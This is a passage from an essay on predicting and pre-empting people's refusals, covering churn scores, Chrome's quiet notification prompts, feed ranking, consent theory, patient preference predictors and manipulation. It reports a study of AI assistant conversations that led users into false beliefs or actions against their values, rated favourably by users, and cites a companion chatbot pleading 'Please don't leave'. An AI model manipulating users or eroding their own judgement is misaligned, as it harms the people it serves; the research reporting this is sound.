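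This is a clear case of predicting an individual's refusal before it reaches its audience. In Kerr and Earle's terms the prediction is preemptive, and a petitioner whom officials stop can't disprove it, just as a traveller on a no-fly list can't. The reporters relied partly on procurement documents, which are strong evidence of what the authorities ordered. But such documents describe a system before it is in use, so they can't show how well it worked or how often officials acted on a score.

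For *Prediction, Pre-emption and Limits to Dissent*, Dencik, Hintz and Carey (2018) interviewed British police about how they used social media data to anticipate protests. The officers combined the software's results with other intelligence and their own judgement, which left them a good deal of discretion. The researchers found that this could bring existing biases into the analysis.

The police also relied on software that companies had developed for marketing. Tools that track what people say about a brand and whose opinions spread furthest need little change to track a demonstration. Marketers use them to find complaints that could hurt sales, but the police were using them on protest, which is a lawful way of refusing what a government or company is doing. The study is good evidence of how some officers described their work, but it doesn't measure how accurately the analysis predicted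 protests. It also concerns protests and the people around them more than scores for individuals.

### Chrome's quieter requests

A system can also stop asking when it predicts a refusal. Many websites ask for permission to send notifications. In *"Shhh...be quiet!"* (2021), Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues at Google report that these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. People granted only 10% of them on computers and 21% on Android phones.

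In February 2020 Google introduced a quieter version of Chrome's notification request, which on a computer replaces the box with a small crossed-out bell in the address bar. People who want the notifications can click the bell to allow them. Chrome switched to the quiet version for people who had repeatedly refused requests, and for everyone visiting websites whose requests most people refused. The prediction was therefore individual only in the first case.

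Google tested the design by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and analysing data from more than 40 million of them. The new version cut unnecessary actions, such as dismissing a prompt, by up to 30%, and lowered the rate of granting permission by less than 5%. These are Google's own results, but a randomised test of this size is far better evidence than is available for most deployed systems.

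In 2022 Google announced a machine-learning model for Chrome that uses a person's earlier choices to predict whether she is likely to grant a website's request. The model runs on her device, so Chrome can make the prediction without sending those choices to Google. If the model predicts a refusal, Chrome silences the prompt, so she doesn't have to say no again and the website gets no extra chance to persuade her.

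The prediction can still be wrong. A person who has refused twenty shopping sites might want alerts from her child's school but not notice the bell. Chrome may never detect the mistake, since a request she overlooks looks much like one she would have refused. The mistake usually does little harm because she can allow the notifications later, but it would do more if Chrome also hid the bell.

Restraint is also easier for Google here than it would be for a subscription business. When Chrome silences a request, the website loses a possible subscriber to its notifications, while Google gets a less annoying browser. A music service that stopped asking customers to stay would itself lose any who might have been persuaded.

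## How inferred preferences compare with what people say they want

Chrome can learn from a person's answers to earlier permission requests, but most services have to rely on weaker evidence, such as what she opened, how long she stayed and what she scrolled past. Researchers call a preference inferred from such behaviour "revealed" and compare it with the one she states. Behaviour is an especially poor guide to refusals, because someone who reads a post to the end and wishes she hadn't seen it leaves the same record as someone who enjoyed it.

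### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person with an impulsive self and a considered self. It introduces the model with an example in which a party guest eats nearly all the chips in a bowl and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or she may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

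In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user views a stream of posts or videos. Each item appeals to her impulsive self with probability $p$, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. When an item appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one, so her considered self can decide to leave only after an item that doesn't. The considered self gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. With every item, she also gives up $W$, the value of what she could have done with the time instead.

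If she visits at all, the expected number of items in a session ($T$) and the expected net value to her considered self ($S$) are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants. The second covers the items she gets through after she has had enough, which take up her time without benefiting her. If the visit would leave her worse off overall, she stays away.

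The table uses invented numbers, with $W = 1$ and $\bar{v} = 2$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 (she stops visiting) |

A platform that sees sessions grow from 10 items to about 20 can't tell from their length whether it has doubled the value of the visit or nearly eliminated it. The platform in the model wants to make the user happy, but it can measure only session length, $T$. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to reorder the user's feed based on her past activity would have the same problem.

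Moreish content isn't always bad for her. If the average value of an item rises from 2 to 2.2 as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, her net value goes up from 10 to 11. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

During the extra items, she has already decided to leave but hasn't managed to, and the platform counts this as engagement. In the moreish rows of the table, her use is heaviest just before she quits, so a churn score that treated heavy use as a sign of contentment would fail to flag her as likely to leave. Something similar may have happened at the daily-deals website, where customers who later unsubscribed had been opening more emails than others.

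The model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. That seems right for someone who regrets a lost evening, but less so for someone who planned to read a report and had a better time watching comedy. The model also can't show how many real sessions resemble the chips example. Finding that out takes data from people who have said what they want.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

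*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's choices with the judgements of 806 American users. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

That February, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

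Twitter users liked the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets were angrier, and the algorithm's choices as a whole left people feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a misleading guide to whether they wanted this kind of political content.

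The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility, mostly because people had rejected tweets from the other political side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one greatly reduced those attacks too.

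A platform that followed people's stated wishes might therefore give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. But the test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked around half of them. People might welcome polite posts from their opponents if more such posts were available. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

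Some of the mismatch may come from counting objections as interest. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked the users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to judge which values each post expressed.

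Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.) But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote ones expressing values that conflicted with the user's own, with a correlation of -0.15.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues cite code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A person who replies to tell someone he is wrong has voiced a refusal, but the algorithm may then show her more posts like the one she objected to.

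This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. The data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. In a second study, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values but aligned very slightly with Republicans'.

### Stated interests and news clicks

The comparison is simpler in a news app where users can list the categories that interest them. Park (*When Exposure Is Not Attention*, 2026) analysed six months of records from one such app, up to June 2026. Of 698 users who had a profile and had clicked on at least one article, 77.22% clicked most often on a category they had listed.

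Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because many people list popular categories. When Park swapped lists between users, the figure was still 61.54%. With random lists of the same length, weighted towards popular categories, it was 54.81%. A user's own list was therefore about 16 percentage points better than someone else's.

Park also compared each person's list with that person's three most-clicked categories, using Jaccard overlap. This is the number of categories that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in either. If someone lists politics, sport, science and health but clicks most on politics, sport and crime, two categories appear in both sets and five appear in at least one, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for the two kinds of chance list.

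The low overlap of 0.23 partly reflects the way overlap is scored. Someone who lists eight categories can't score above 3/8, or 0.375, even if her three favourites are all on the list. Many people also clicked very little, and the average rose to 0.31 among those with at least ten clicks. About two-thirds of clicks came from headline sections, where a sports fan might open a story about an earthquake without her interests having changed.

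The records are less useful for finding refusals. A person who leaves crime off her list may hate crime stories or may just not have thought of them. If she lists science but never clicks on it, she may have lost interest, or she may read the headlines and feel informed. To learn what people would refuse, the app would have to ask them.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, came closer to asking people what they want. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts. Participants then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had engaged with both about equally in the mock feed.

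The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one and ended up with 20 participants. They defined the gap as engaging with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. If they applied that limit to each kind of post separately, one coin was hardly a refusal, since an equal split would have been 1.25 coins per post.

In interviews, the same people arranged a feed for a fictional user. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did, though they were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. This is more encouraging than the Twitter result, but people choosing for someone else while a researcher watches may choose what they think a person ought to read.

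### Clicks and silences that people mean as messages

Behaviour is harder to interpret when people know a system is learning from it. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty-one said they marked posts as "Not interested". Twenty skipped posts on purpose to influence what the app showed them, and 14 clicked on posts for the same reason.

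One woman preferred skipping posts to marking them "Not interested" because she worried that a post many people marked that way might not reach those who needed it. Others skipped posts because their feeds had become repetitive. A system that treats every skip as dislike of the topic will misread some of these people.

Twelve interviewees said they had stopped using an app or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One did it to "let the recommendation system cool down". A churn model could easily flag such a person as likely to leave and trigger a discount offer, when she wants fewer videos about the same thing. Most interviewees were aged 18 to 25, so the numbers can't show how common these habits are.

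Silence is hard to interpret even when a service has asked a direct question. *Designing Consent* reports a field experiment that randomly varied the cookie banners people saw on websites. Many people closed the banner without choosing anything. When the design didn't push them either way, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. But when an option took extra clicks to reach, many chose whatever was easier, so even an explicit answer depends partly on the banner's design.

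### When approval misleads

What people say they want isn't always a better guide than what a system infers. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had turned off personalised recommendations, for privacy or to avoid getting addicted. All three turned them back on because the ordinary feed was less relevant and engaging. They may have learned what they really preferred, or they may have given in to impulse, and neither choice of setting proves which.

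A more serious weakness of ratings is that people can mark down only the harm they notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for what they call "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

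To see how people felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when the conversation showed signs of actual harm. Ratings were still above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted or made a judgement against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

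The low ratings are weaker evidence than they look because Sharma and colleagues identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret, which favored unhappy users. They also can't tell how the same people would have rated a different reply. The study covers only Claude, and two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

High ratings for these conversations don't automatically lead a model to produce more of them. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, and use it to train the assistant. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, a standard preference model favoured such replies about as much as others and didn't reliably discourage them.

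A second rating a week later would probably catch more people who regretted sending a message, but not those who still believed what the assistant had told them.

### Being served without being asked

Even if behaviour were a perfect guide to what people want, they might still prefer to make the choice themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this by asking Americans about "predictive shopping", in which a seller sends people things before they order them. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) reports that most people rejected the idea and preferred to choose actively.

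In one survey, about 500 people considered an online bookseller that knows what a customer will want to buy before she does. Asked whether they would join a scheme in which the seller sent them those books and charged their credit card, 59% said no and 41% said yes, even though they could return any book for a refund or leave the scheme. When asked about enrolling people automatically, 71% disapproved.

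Since the question described the predictions as accurate, the answers suggest that many people object to more than mistakes. They may enjoy choosing books, or dislike a company having that much information about them. Some may also have doubted that the seller could be so accurate. The answers are more than ten years old and concern an imaginary scheme, so people might behave differently if offered a real one.

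The survey asked about predicting a purchase, and people may feel differently about predicting a refusal. A customer might be pleased if a company cancelled a subscription she had forgotten about, or furious if it cancelled one she was saving for the winter. She can return a mistaken purchase at the post office, but a mistaken refusal could make her miss something without ever learning of it.

### Why most flagged people may not be refusers

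Even an accurate test will flag many people by mistake if few people refuse. Suppose that 5 in every 100 subscribers would cancel if the firm left them alone. A test correctly identifies 90% of those who would cancel and 90% of those who wouldn't. Among 1,000 subscribers, the results would be:

| | Would cancel | Would stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
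| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged subscribers, or 32%, would cancel. The same calculation in probabilities is

$$P(\text{cancel} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

The test wrongly flags only a tenth of the people who would stay, but 19 times as many people would stay as would cancel. It classifies 90% of subscribers correctly, while a firm that flagged nobody would classify 95% correctly.

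The test is still useful, because a flagged subscriber is more than six times as likely to cancel as the average one. But the firm shouldn't confuse the test's accuracy with the chance that a particular person will leave. A well-calibrated score, unlike a yes-or-no label, gives that chance directly, because about 70% of people with a score of 70% leave.

Flagging a fixed share of customers can make things worse. If 5% would leave and the firm flags the riskiest fifth, as the ready-made list in Google Analytics does, at least three-quarters of those flagged would have stayed. This is true even if the model ranks everyone perfectly, because the firm flags 200 of every 1,000 customers and only 50 would leave.

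The calculation gives a much better result for Chrome, because people on computers granted only about 10% of notification requests. If a test with the same 90% accuracy flagged requests that people wouldn't grant, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

How much the mistakes matter depends on what the firm does next. If it sends the 95 loyal subscribers an unnecessary discount, it loses some money. If it instead makes the cancel button harder for them to find, they may not notice until they try to cancel.

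### The refusal that nobody observes

Once the firm has acted, it can't check whether a flagged subscriber would have cancelled. Suppose it offers all 140 flagged subscribers a discount and they all stay. A manager might report that the firm saved 140 customers, although 95 of them would have stayed anyway.

Retraining the model on these results could make it worse. In the new records, none of the 140 flagged subscribers left, while 5 of the 860 others did. If the retraining ignored the discounts, the model would treat the old warning signs as signs of loyalty. Recording who got a discount wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone with the warning signs got one, so the firm has no similar subscribers without a discount to compare them with.

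The firm finds out that its test missed someone who wanted to leave when she leaves. But if the test flags someone who would have stayed anyway, the firm may count her staying as a success. A firm that corrects only the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to flag more and more people.

A service that withholds something may never get evidence that it was wrong to do so, as with the requests that Chrome silences. If a news app stops showing someone crime stories, her record will contain no clicks on them, just as it would if she had no interest in them.

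A firm can avoid this problem by leaving a random group of flagged people alone, as the field trials did. If the true rate were 32%, the firm would need to leave about 335 people alone to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points. Similarly, a news app could keep showing a few crime stories to a random group of the readers it predicts will ignore them.

This corrects the average but not the individual case, because the firm still can't tell which of the people it contacted would have cancelled. It could ask people before doing anything else and compare their answers with the prediction. But the question may make someone think about leaving, as the South American operator's phone calls seem to have done, so the firm would have caused some of the refusals it recorded.

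## Arguments about consent and autonomy

A firm that asks subscribers whether they want to stay may prompt some of them to leave, so it has a reason to rely on its prediction and say nothing. Whether this is permissible depends partly on what consent is, which philosophers dispute.

### Consent as a state of mind or an act

Consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise wrong the person consenting. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger uses the example of a mug. A friend may not normally take it, but its owner can lend it to him.

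Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, describes two accounts of what the owner of a mug has to do to consent to someone taking it. On the Mental View, she only has to make up her mind, for instance by deciding that she would have no complaint if he took it. On the Behavioral View, she has to do something that other people can observe. Dougherty defends a version of the Behavioral View that he first set out in a 2015 article, "Yes Means Yes". He argues that consent always requires some public behaviour and, when the stakes are high, communication.

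His argument, as Smith (2024) summarises it in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, starts from accountability. A person must be able to confront someone who acted without her consent and expect him to make it up to her. This requires both of them to believe that she didn't consent, and each to believe that the other believes it. Creating this shared belief requires public behaviour, which typically has to be communication.

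Bolinger argues from risk instead. She imagines a world without consent, where surgery is permissible only if the patient really wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate on him. If he is mistaken about what he wants, she will have wronged him and may owe him compensation even though he asked, so a careful surgeon might well decline. Consent solves this problem because Arnold, by agreeing, takes on the risk of being wrong about his own wishes. A private attitude couldn't do this because Beth couldn't detect it.

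In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) accept that a promise needs communication but deny that consent does. Defenders of the Mental View, which holds that consent is a state of mind, separate permission from blame and treat words as evidence of consent. If a friend takes a mug that its owner was privately happy to lend, he hasn't wronged her, but he deserves blame if he had no good reason to think she was happy to lend it.

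Critics also object that Dougherty's view makes very different people equally guilty. In Dougherty's own version of the objection, two shy people both want sex, neither shows it, and they go ahead. On his view this is wrong, and so is going ahead with someone known to be unwilling. Dougherty accepts that both acts are wrong but replies that acting against a person's will is much worse than acting without their communicated consent.

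The dispute is unresolved, partly because philosophers have opposite intuitions about the same cases. But a prediction isn't consent on either view. On the Mental View it is only evidence of consent, and on the Behavioral View the person hasn't yet done what would give permission. A website that expects a visitor to accept notifications still has to ask her, but it can leave her alone if it expects her to refuse, because it doesn't need permission not to send them.

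Cancelling a subscription is more complicated because it withdraws consent the subscriber gave when she joined. If withdrawal works like consent, then on the Behavioral View the firm may keep charging her until she tells it to stop. On the Mental View, the firm's permission ends when she changes her mind, although the firm is blameless if it has no idea that she has. A firm that has given her a churn score of 70% has some idea, so the Mental View, though it seems friendlier to prediction, gives the firm more reason to ask her than the Behavioral View does.

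### Predicting for patients who cannot speak

Using a prediction in place of a person's answer is easiest to defend when the person can't answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

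When a patient can't make a decision, the usual standard is "substituted judgment", which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a review in which relatives misjudged a family member's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases.

Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations and find how the answers varied with characteristics such as age and sex. Software would then use these patterns to estimate what a patient like S would want. Doctors and relatives could treat the estimate as an aid to discussion or as a default. A relative's objection would be enough to override a weak default, but overriding a strong one would require compelling evidence that it conflicted with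 the patient's values.

Critics replied that S's treatment shouldn't depend on what other young women want. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and other writing. They haven't yet tested one. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team's prototype, which used different methods, reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is only slightly higher than the relatives' accuracy in the review, and the two figures come from different tests.

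*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) poses a dilemma for the personalised version. If S once wrote to a friend that she wouldn't want to live like this, her family can read the email and see when she wrote it and whether she was joking. If her files contain nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while sounding like her. Marchegiani would instead use software to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word. The dilemma may be incomplete, because many weak clues could together reveal a preference that S never stated, though her family would then find it hard to check the result.

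Patients may also care how other people work out their wishes. Someone might trust her sister's guess but not a model trained on her own social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to use the predictor and which records it could draw on.

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction would be worth less than an instruction from the patient. They follow the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call a competent person's choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". S would have made a decision by writing an instruction, while a prediction can only estimate what she would have decided.

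Unlike an incapacitated patient, a person who can speak can make the decision herself, and being asked may lead her to think about a question she hasn't settled. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as authenticity from autonomy as sovereignty. A prediction may support authenticity by helping doctors choose treatment that fits a patient's preferences. It doesn't support sovereignty, because it doesn't help her understand her options, form a decision and express it.

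Earp and colleagues (2026) say that a predictor should aim at a patient's deeper values, not at whatever she would actually have said. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold a drip from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. That seems reasonable, but if she were awake and competent and said no, they could reassure her or look for another way to give the drug, and they would generally have to accept her answer. A music service that overrode a cancellation because the subscriber "deep down" loved music would be treating her as if she couldn't decide for herself.

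The purposes also differ, because a hospital would predict a refusal in order to respect it, while a firm usually wants to prevent it.

Prediction can still help people who are able to answer. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that software could draft a patient's instructions while she is well, for her to correct and approve. A music service could likewise write, "You haven't listened for three months. Do you want to cancel?" Answering such questions all day would be tiresome, though, and Dougherty requires communication only when the stakes are high. Chrome's silencing of notification requests seems acceptable because the stakes are low, especially as people can reverse the decision.

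### Manipulation and hidden influence

Even a firm that lets people cancel may influence whether they want to. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

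Suppose a firm predicts that a subscriber is about to cancel and that guilt would stop her. It sends her a friendly note about the small artists who depend on her. She doesn't know why she received the note, so she can't take the firm's purpose into account when she decides. Susser and colleagues argue that such influence undermines her autonomy because it interferes with her ability to decide for herself.

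Some manipulation is done openly. A companion chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" hides very little. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. They suggest that manipulation might consist of an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without her permission.

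This definition covers the chatbot if its plea is deliberate and makes the user want to stay. But it also seems to cover a friend who talks her out of cancelling by correctly pointing out that the rival service is worse. It doesn't cover the buried cancel button, which leaves her preferences unchanged. Susser and colleagues' definition fits the button better, at least if she doesn't realise that the firm moved it because of her score.

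One practical test is whether the influence would still work if the company explained it. "We're offering you a discount because we think you may cancel" might still persuade a customer to stay. "We've moved the cancel button because we think you may want it" would probably make her angry. The test works well for hidden influence, but not for open pressure such as a chatbot's plea to stay, which some people would give in to even if they understood it.

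### Constant adjustment and lost time

An ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, is the same for everyone. In what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a "hypernudge", software keeps adjusting what each person sees as it learns from their responses. Yeung argues that this makes the nudge more powerful and harder to notice.

In the persuasion experiments, using personal information made messages only a little more persuasive, but choosing each reply by its predicted effect sometimes made them much more so. A hypernudge is equally hard to notice whether it works well or badly. Two subscribers who compare a fixed cancellation page will see the same thing, but if the page changes with each person's score, neither can tell from her own screen what the firm is doing.

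Constant adjustment can also benefit the user. When a user refuses a suggestion, the open-source assistant Leon learns to make similar ones less often. The objection is therefore stronger when a system learns how to get past someone's refusals than when it learns to respect them.

The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy argues that predictive systems bypass reflection. They use fragments of behaviour and statistical profiles, so they can operate without addressing a person who could explain what she wants and why. Nobody wants to explain every song she skips, but refusing something often helps people work out what they think. A subscriber may only realise that she dislikes the adverts, and not the music, when she writes a complaint. If the service keeps adjusting her playlists at the first sign of boredom, she may never write it.

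Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré, in *From pre-emption to slowness*, argue that pre-emption also takes away the time to deliberate. Their main example is policing. A visible security camera deters people by warning them of the consequences, and leaves them to decide. Predictive software sends a patrol to where a crime is predicted, and the person the patrol is meant to stop may know nothing until the police arrive. This treats the symptom without addressing the cause. Because the aim is to act as early as possible, it also leaves no time for the deliberation on which both personal choice and politics depend.

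A study of how British police use predictive systems found that officers insisted on their own professional judgement. In the Avon and Somerset force, however, front-line staff who went against the model had to record and explain their decision. This rule makes it easier to follow the prediction than to override it, even if a person formally decides.

The argument applies only partly to subscriptions. A customer is no worse off when a service fixes a fault before it annoys her, and she can still think about leaving after she gets an early discount. Delay doesn't always help her either, and what matters is whether she controls it. Members didn't need Amazon's four cancellation pages to give them time to reconsider, though Amazon could have defended the pages that way. A member who wants time to think can close the first page and come back tomorrow, and one who has already decided gains nothing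 from three more.

### Unequal power

The objections so far concern what a firm does to one person. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) call these objections "interactional" and argue that "structural" ones, about how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, are more convincing. They examine the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with interventions that shape their behaviour. This use includes distinguishing "persuadables" from "do not disturbs", people whom contact would put off, as uplift models do.

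Privacy shows the difference between the two approaches. A subscriber might object that a firm has no right to use her listening history to predict that she will cancel, because the data is hers. Benn and Lazar doubt that she has sole control over ordinary behavioural data, since she and the service produced it together. She could reply that the data reveals something sensitive. But many different sets of records usually support the same inference, so no particular record is necessary. The model also learned from other people's records, which she has no right to control.

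The structural objection avoids this difficulty. One company may hold predictions about millions of people and test messages on them, while each customer sees only her own screen. Each customer may lose only a month's fee, but the total loss may be large. Benn and Lazar conclude that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy, because companies have acquired this power without the authority that would justify it.

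This argument has a drawback, which its proponents acknowledge. No individual has a claim to a particular distribution of power, so people have to decide together what they want. They might decide to keep a good deal of automated influence, since it also helps them navigate an internet too large to search by hand. The argument is more useful for deciding who should make the rules than for judging whether a particular retention message wrongs its recipient. It also has little force against a local gym that uses a model to predict which members will cancel.

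### Whether later contentment justifies the influence

A firm may not be able to answer these objections by pointing out that the people it kept are happy, for a reason the philosopher Jon Elster explains in *Sour Grapes* (1983). People's preferences can shift to fit what is available without their intending it, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences "adaptive" and distinguishes this process from deliberately training oneself to want something else.

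If the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, his contentment is a poor reason to keep them out of reach. Similarly, if a subscriber grew fond of a service over a year only because she couldn't find the cancel button, her fondness is a poor reason to keep the button hidden. Elster suggests a partial test. If someone is free both to do a thing and not to do it, her wanting to do it can't simply be a way of coping with having no choice. The firm could therefore make the button easy to find. If the subscriber still stays, her wanting the service is probably not just a way of coping with being unable to leave.

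The test doesn't cover influence that leaves every option open. Recommendations may have made the subscriber fonder of the service even though the cancel button was always visible. In that case, the influence produced her contentment, as it did with Bob and his conspiracy theories, so her contentment can't show that the firm acted well.

Education also shapes preferences. A child whose parents make her practise the piano may be glad of it at 30, and it is hard to believe that her gladness counts for nothing. It is an excellent reason not to take the piano away, but whether her parents were entitled to make her practise is a separate question. To justify the lessons, they need a reason they already had when she was seven, such as their responsibility for her and a reasonable belief that music would enrich her life. A firm that changed a customer's preferences only to collect next month's fee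 had no such reason, and the customer's later contentment can't supply one, since otherwise a firm would be better justified the more thoroughly it changed people.

### The defence of anticipation

Taken too far, these objections would rule out ordinary kindness. A host who notices that a guest is tired ends the evening so that the guest doesn't have to make an excuse. A good waiter replaces a cold dish before the diner complains. Neither asks first, and asking would partly defeat the purpose. A firm that refused to act on predictions would have to wait until its customers were angry enough to write in, and some would leave rather than complain.

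A firm cannot avoid influencing people. The cancel button has to go somewhere, and its position will affect how many people press it, even if the designer chooses not to measure the effect. Doing nothing also affects people, since it would have left the South American mobile operator's customers on plans that cost them too much.

People also sometimes want to be talked out of a refusal. A woman learning Portuguese may ask her language app to nag her whenever she seems about to give up, because she knows she always quits in the third month. When the app softens her predicted refusal, it is doing what she asked it to do.

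These are good arguments, but they don't justify everything that firms do. The host ends the evening for the guest's sake, but he could act on the same prediction by hiding her coat to keep her there. No position for the cancel button is neutral, but a firm can put it where people are likely to look. Moving it because a particular customer wants to press it is a separate decision that needs its own justification. The language learner also gave her permission in advance, which most people with a churn score haven't done.

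A firm can meet these replies without being selfless. Benn and Lazar note that automated influence typically aims both to benefit the user and make a profit. A music service that repairs playlists only to protect its revenue still does what its customers would have asked for. The difference is whether customers get what they want, and a firm can profit either way.

### Preferences about changing one's preferences

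Ashton and Franklin argue that recommender systems need to know about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A language learner, for example, wants her future preferences to differ from the ones she expects to have. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. Someone else may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. She may still not want to lose that pleasure in future, so a system can't infer what she wants to become from what she feels guilty about.

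People also have preferences about how their tastes change. A subscriber might be glad to come to love jazz by exploring it, but object if the service caused the change by hiding all other music. Ashton and Franklin criticise Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifting preferences because it applies whether or not the user would welcome the shift.

One proposal is for a recommender to predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask her before showing it. Film classification does something similar by warning people about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender could also show the user what it has inferred about her. If it has inferred that she likes musicals from the 1970s, she could reply that she only watched a few with her mother.

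The first part of the proposal is not yet feasible because it requires predicting how a recommendation will change a person's tastes. The feed experiments produced only rough estimates of average effects on attitudes. Letting people correct what a system has inferred about them is much easier.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the objection that a system that needs a user's approval could try to change her meta-preferences (her preferences about what to prefer), and then change her preferences with her agreement. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they don't know how easily a recommender could shift them. Asking the user what she thinks of her meta-preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because a system might shape that answer too.

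Holding the service to the wishes she recorded on joining could lock her into them, the same problem as with initial reward in Carroll and colleagues' model. It might be better for someone with no stake in her answer to ask her again from time to time, but this would come too late if the system had already changed what she approves of. Meta-preferences are therefore a good safeguard against a system that changes people by accident, but a weaker one against a company that profits from a particular answer.

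### Fixing, arguing and hiding

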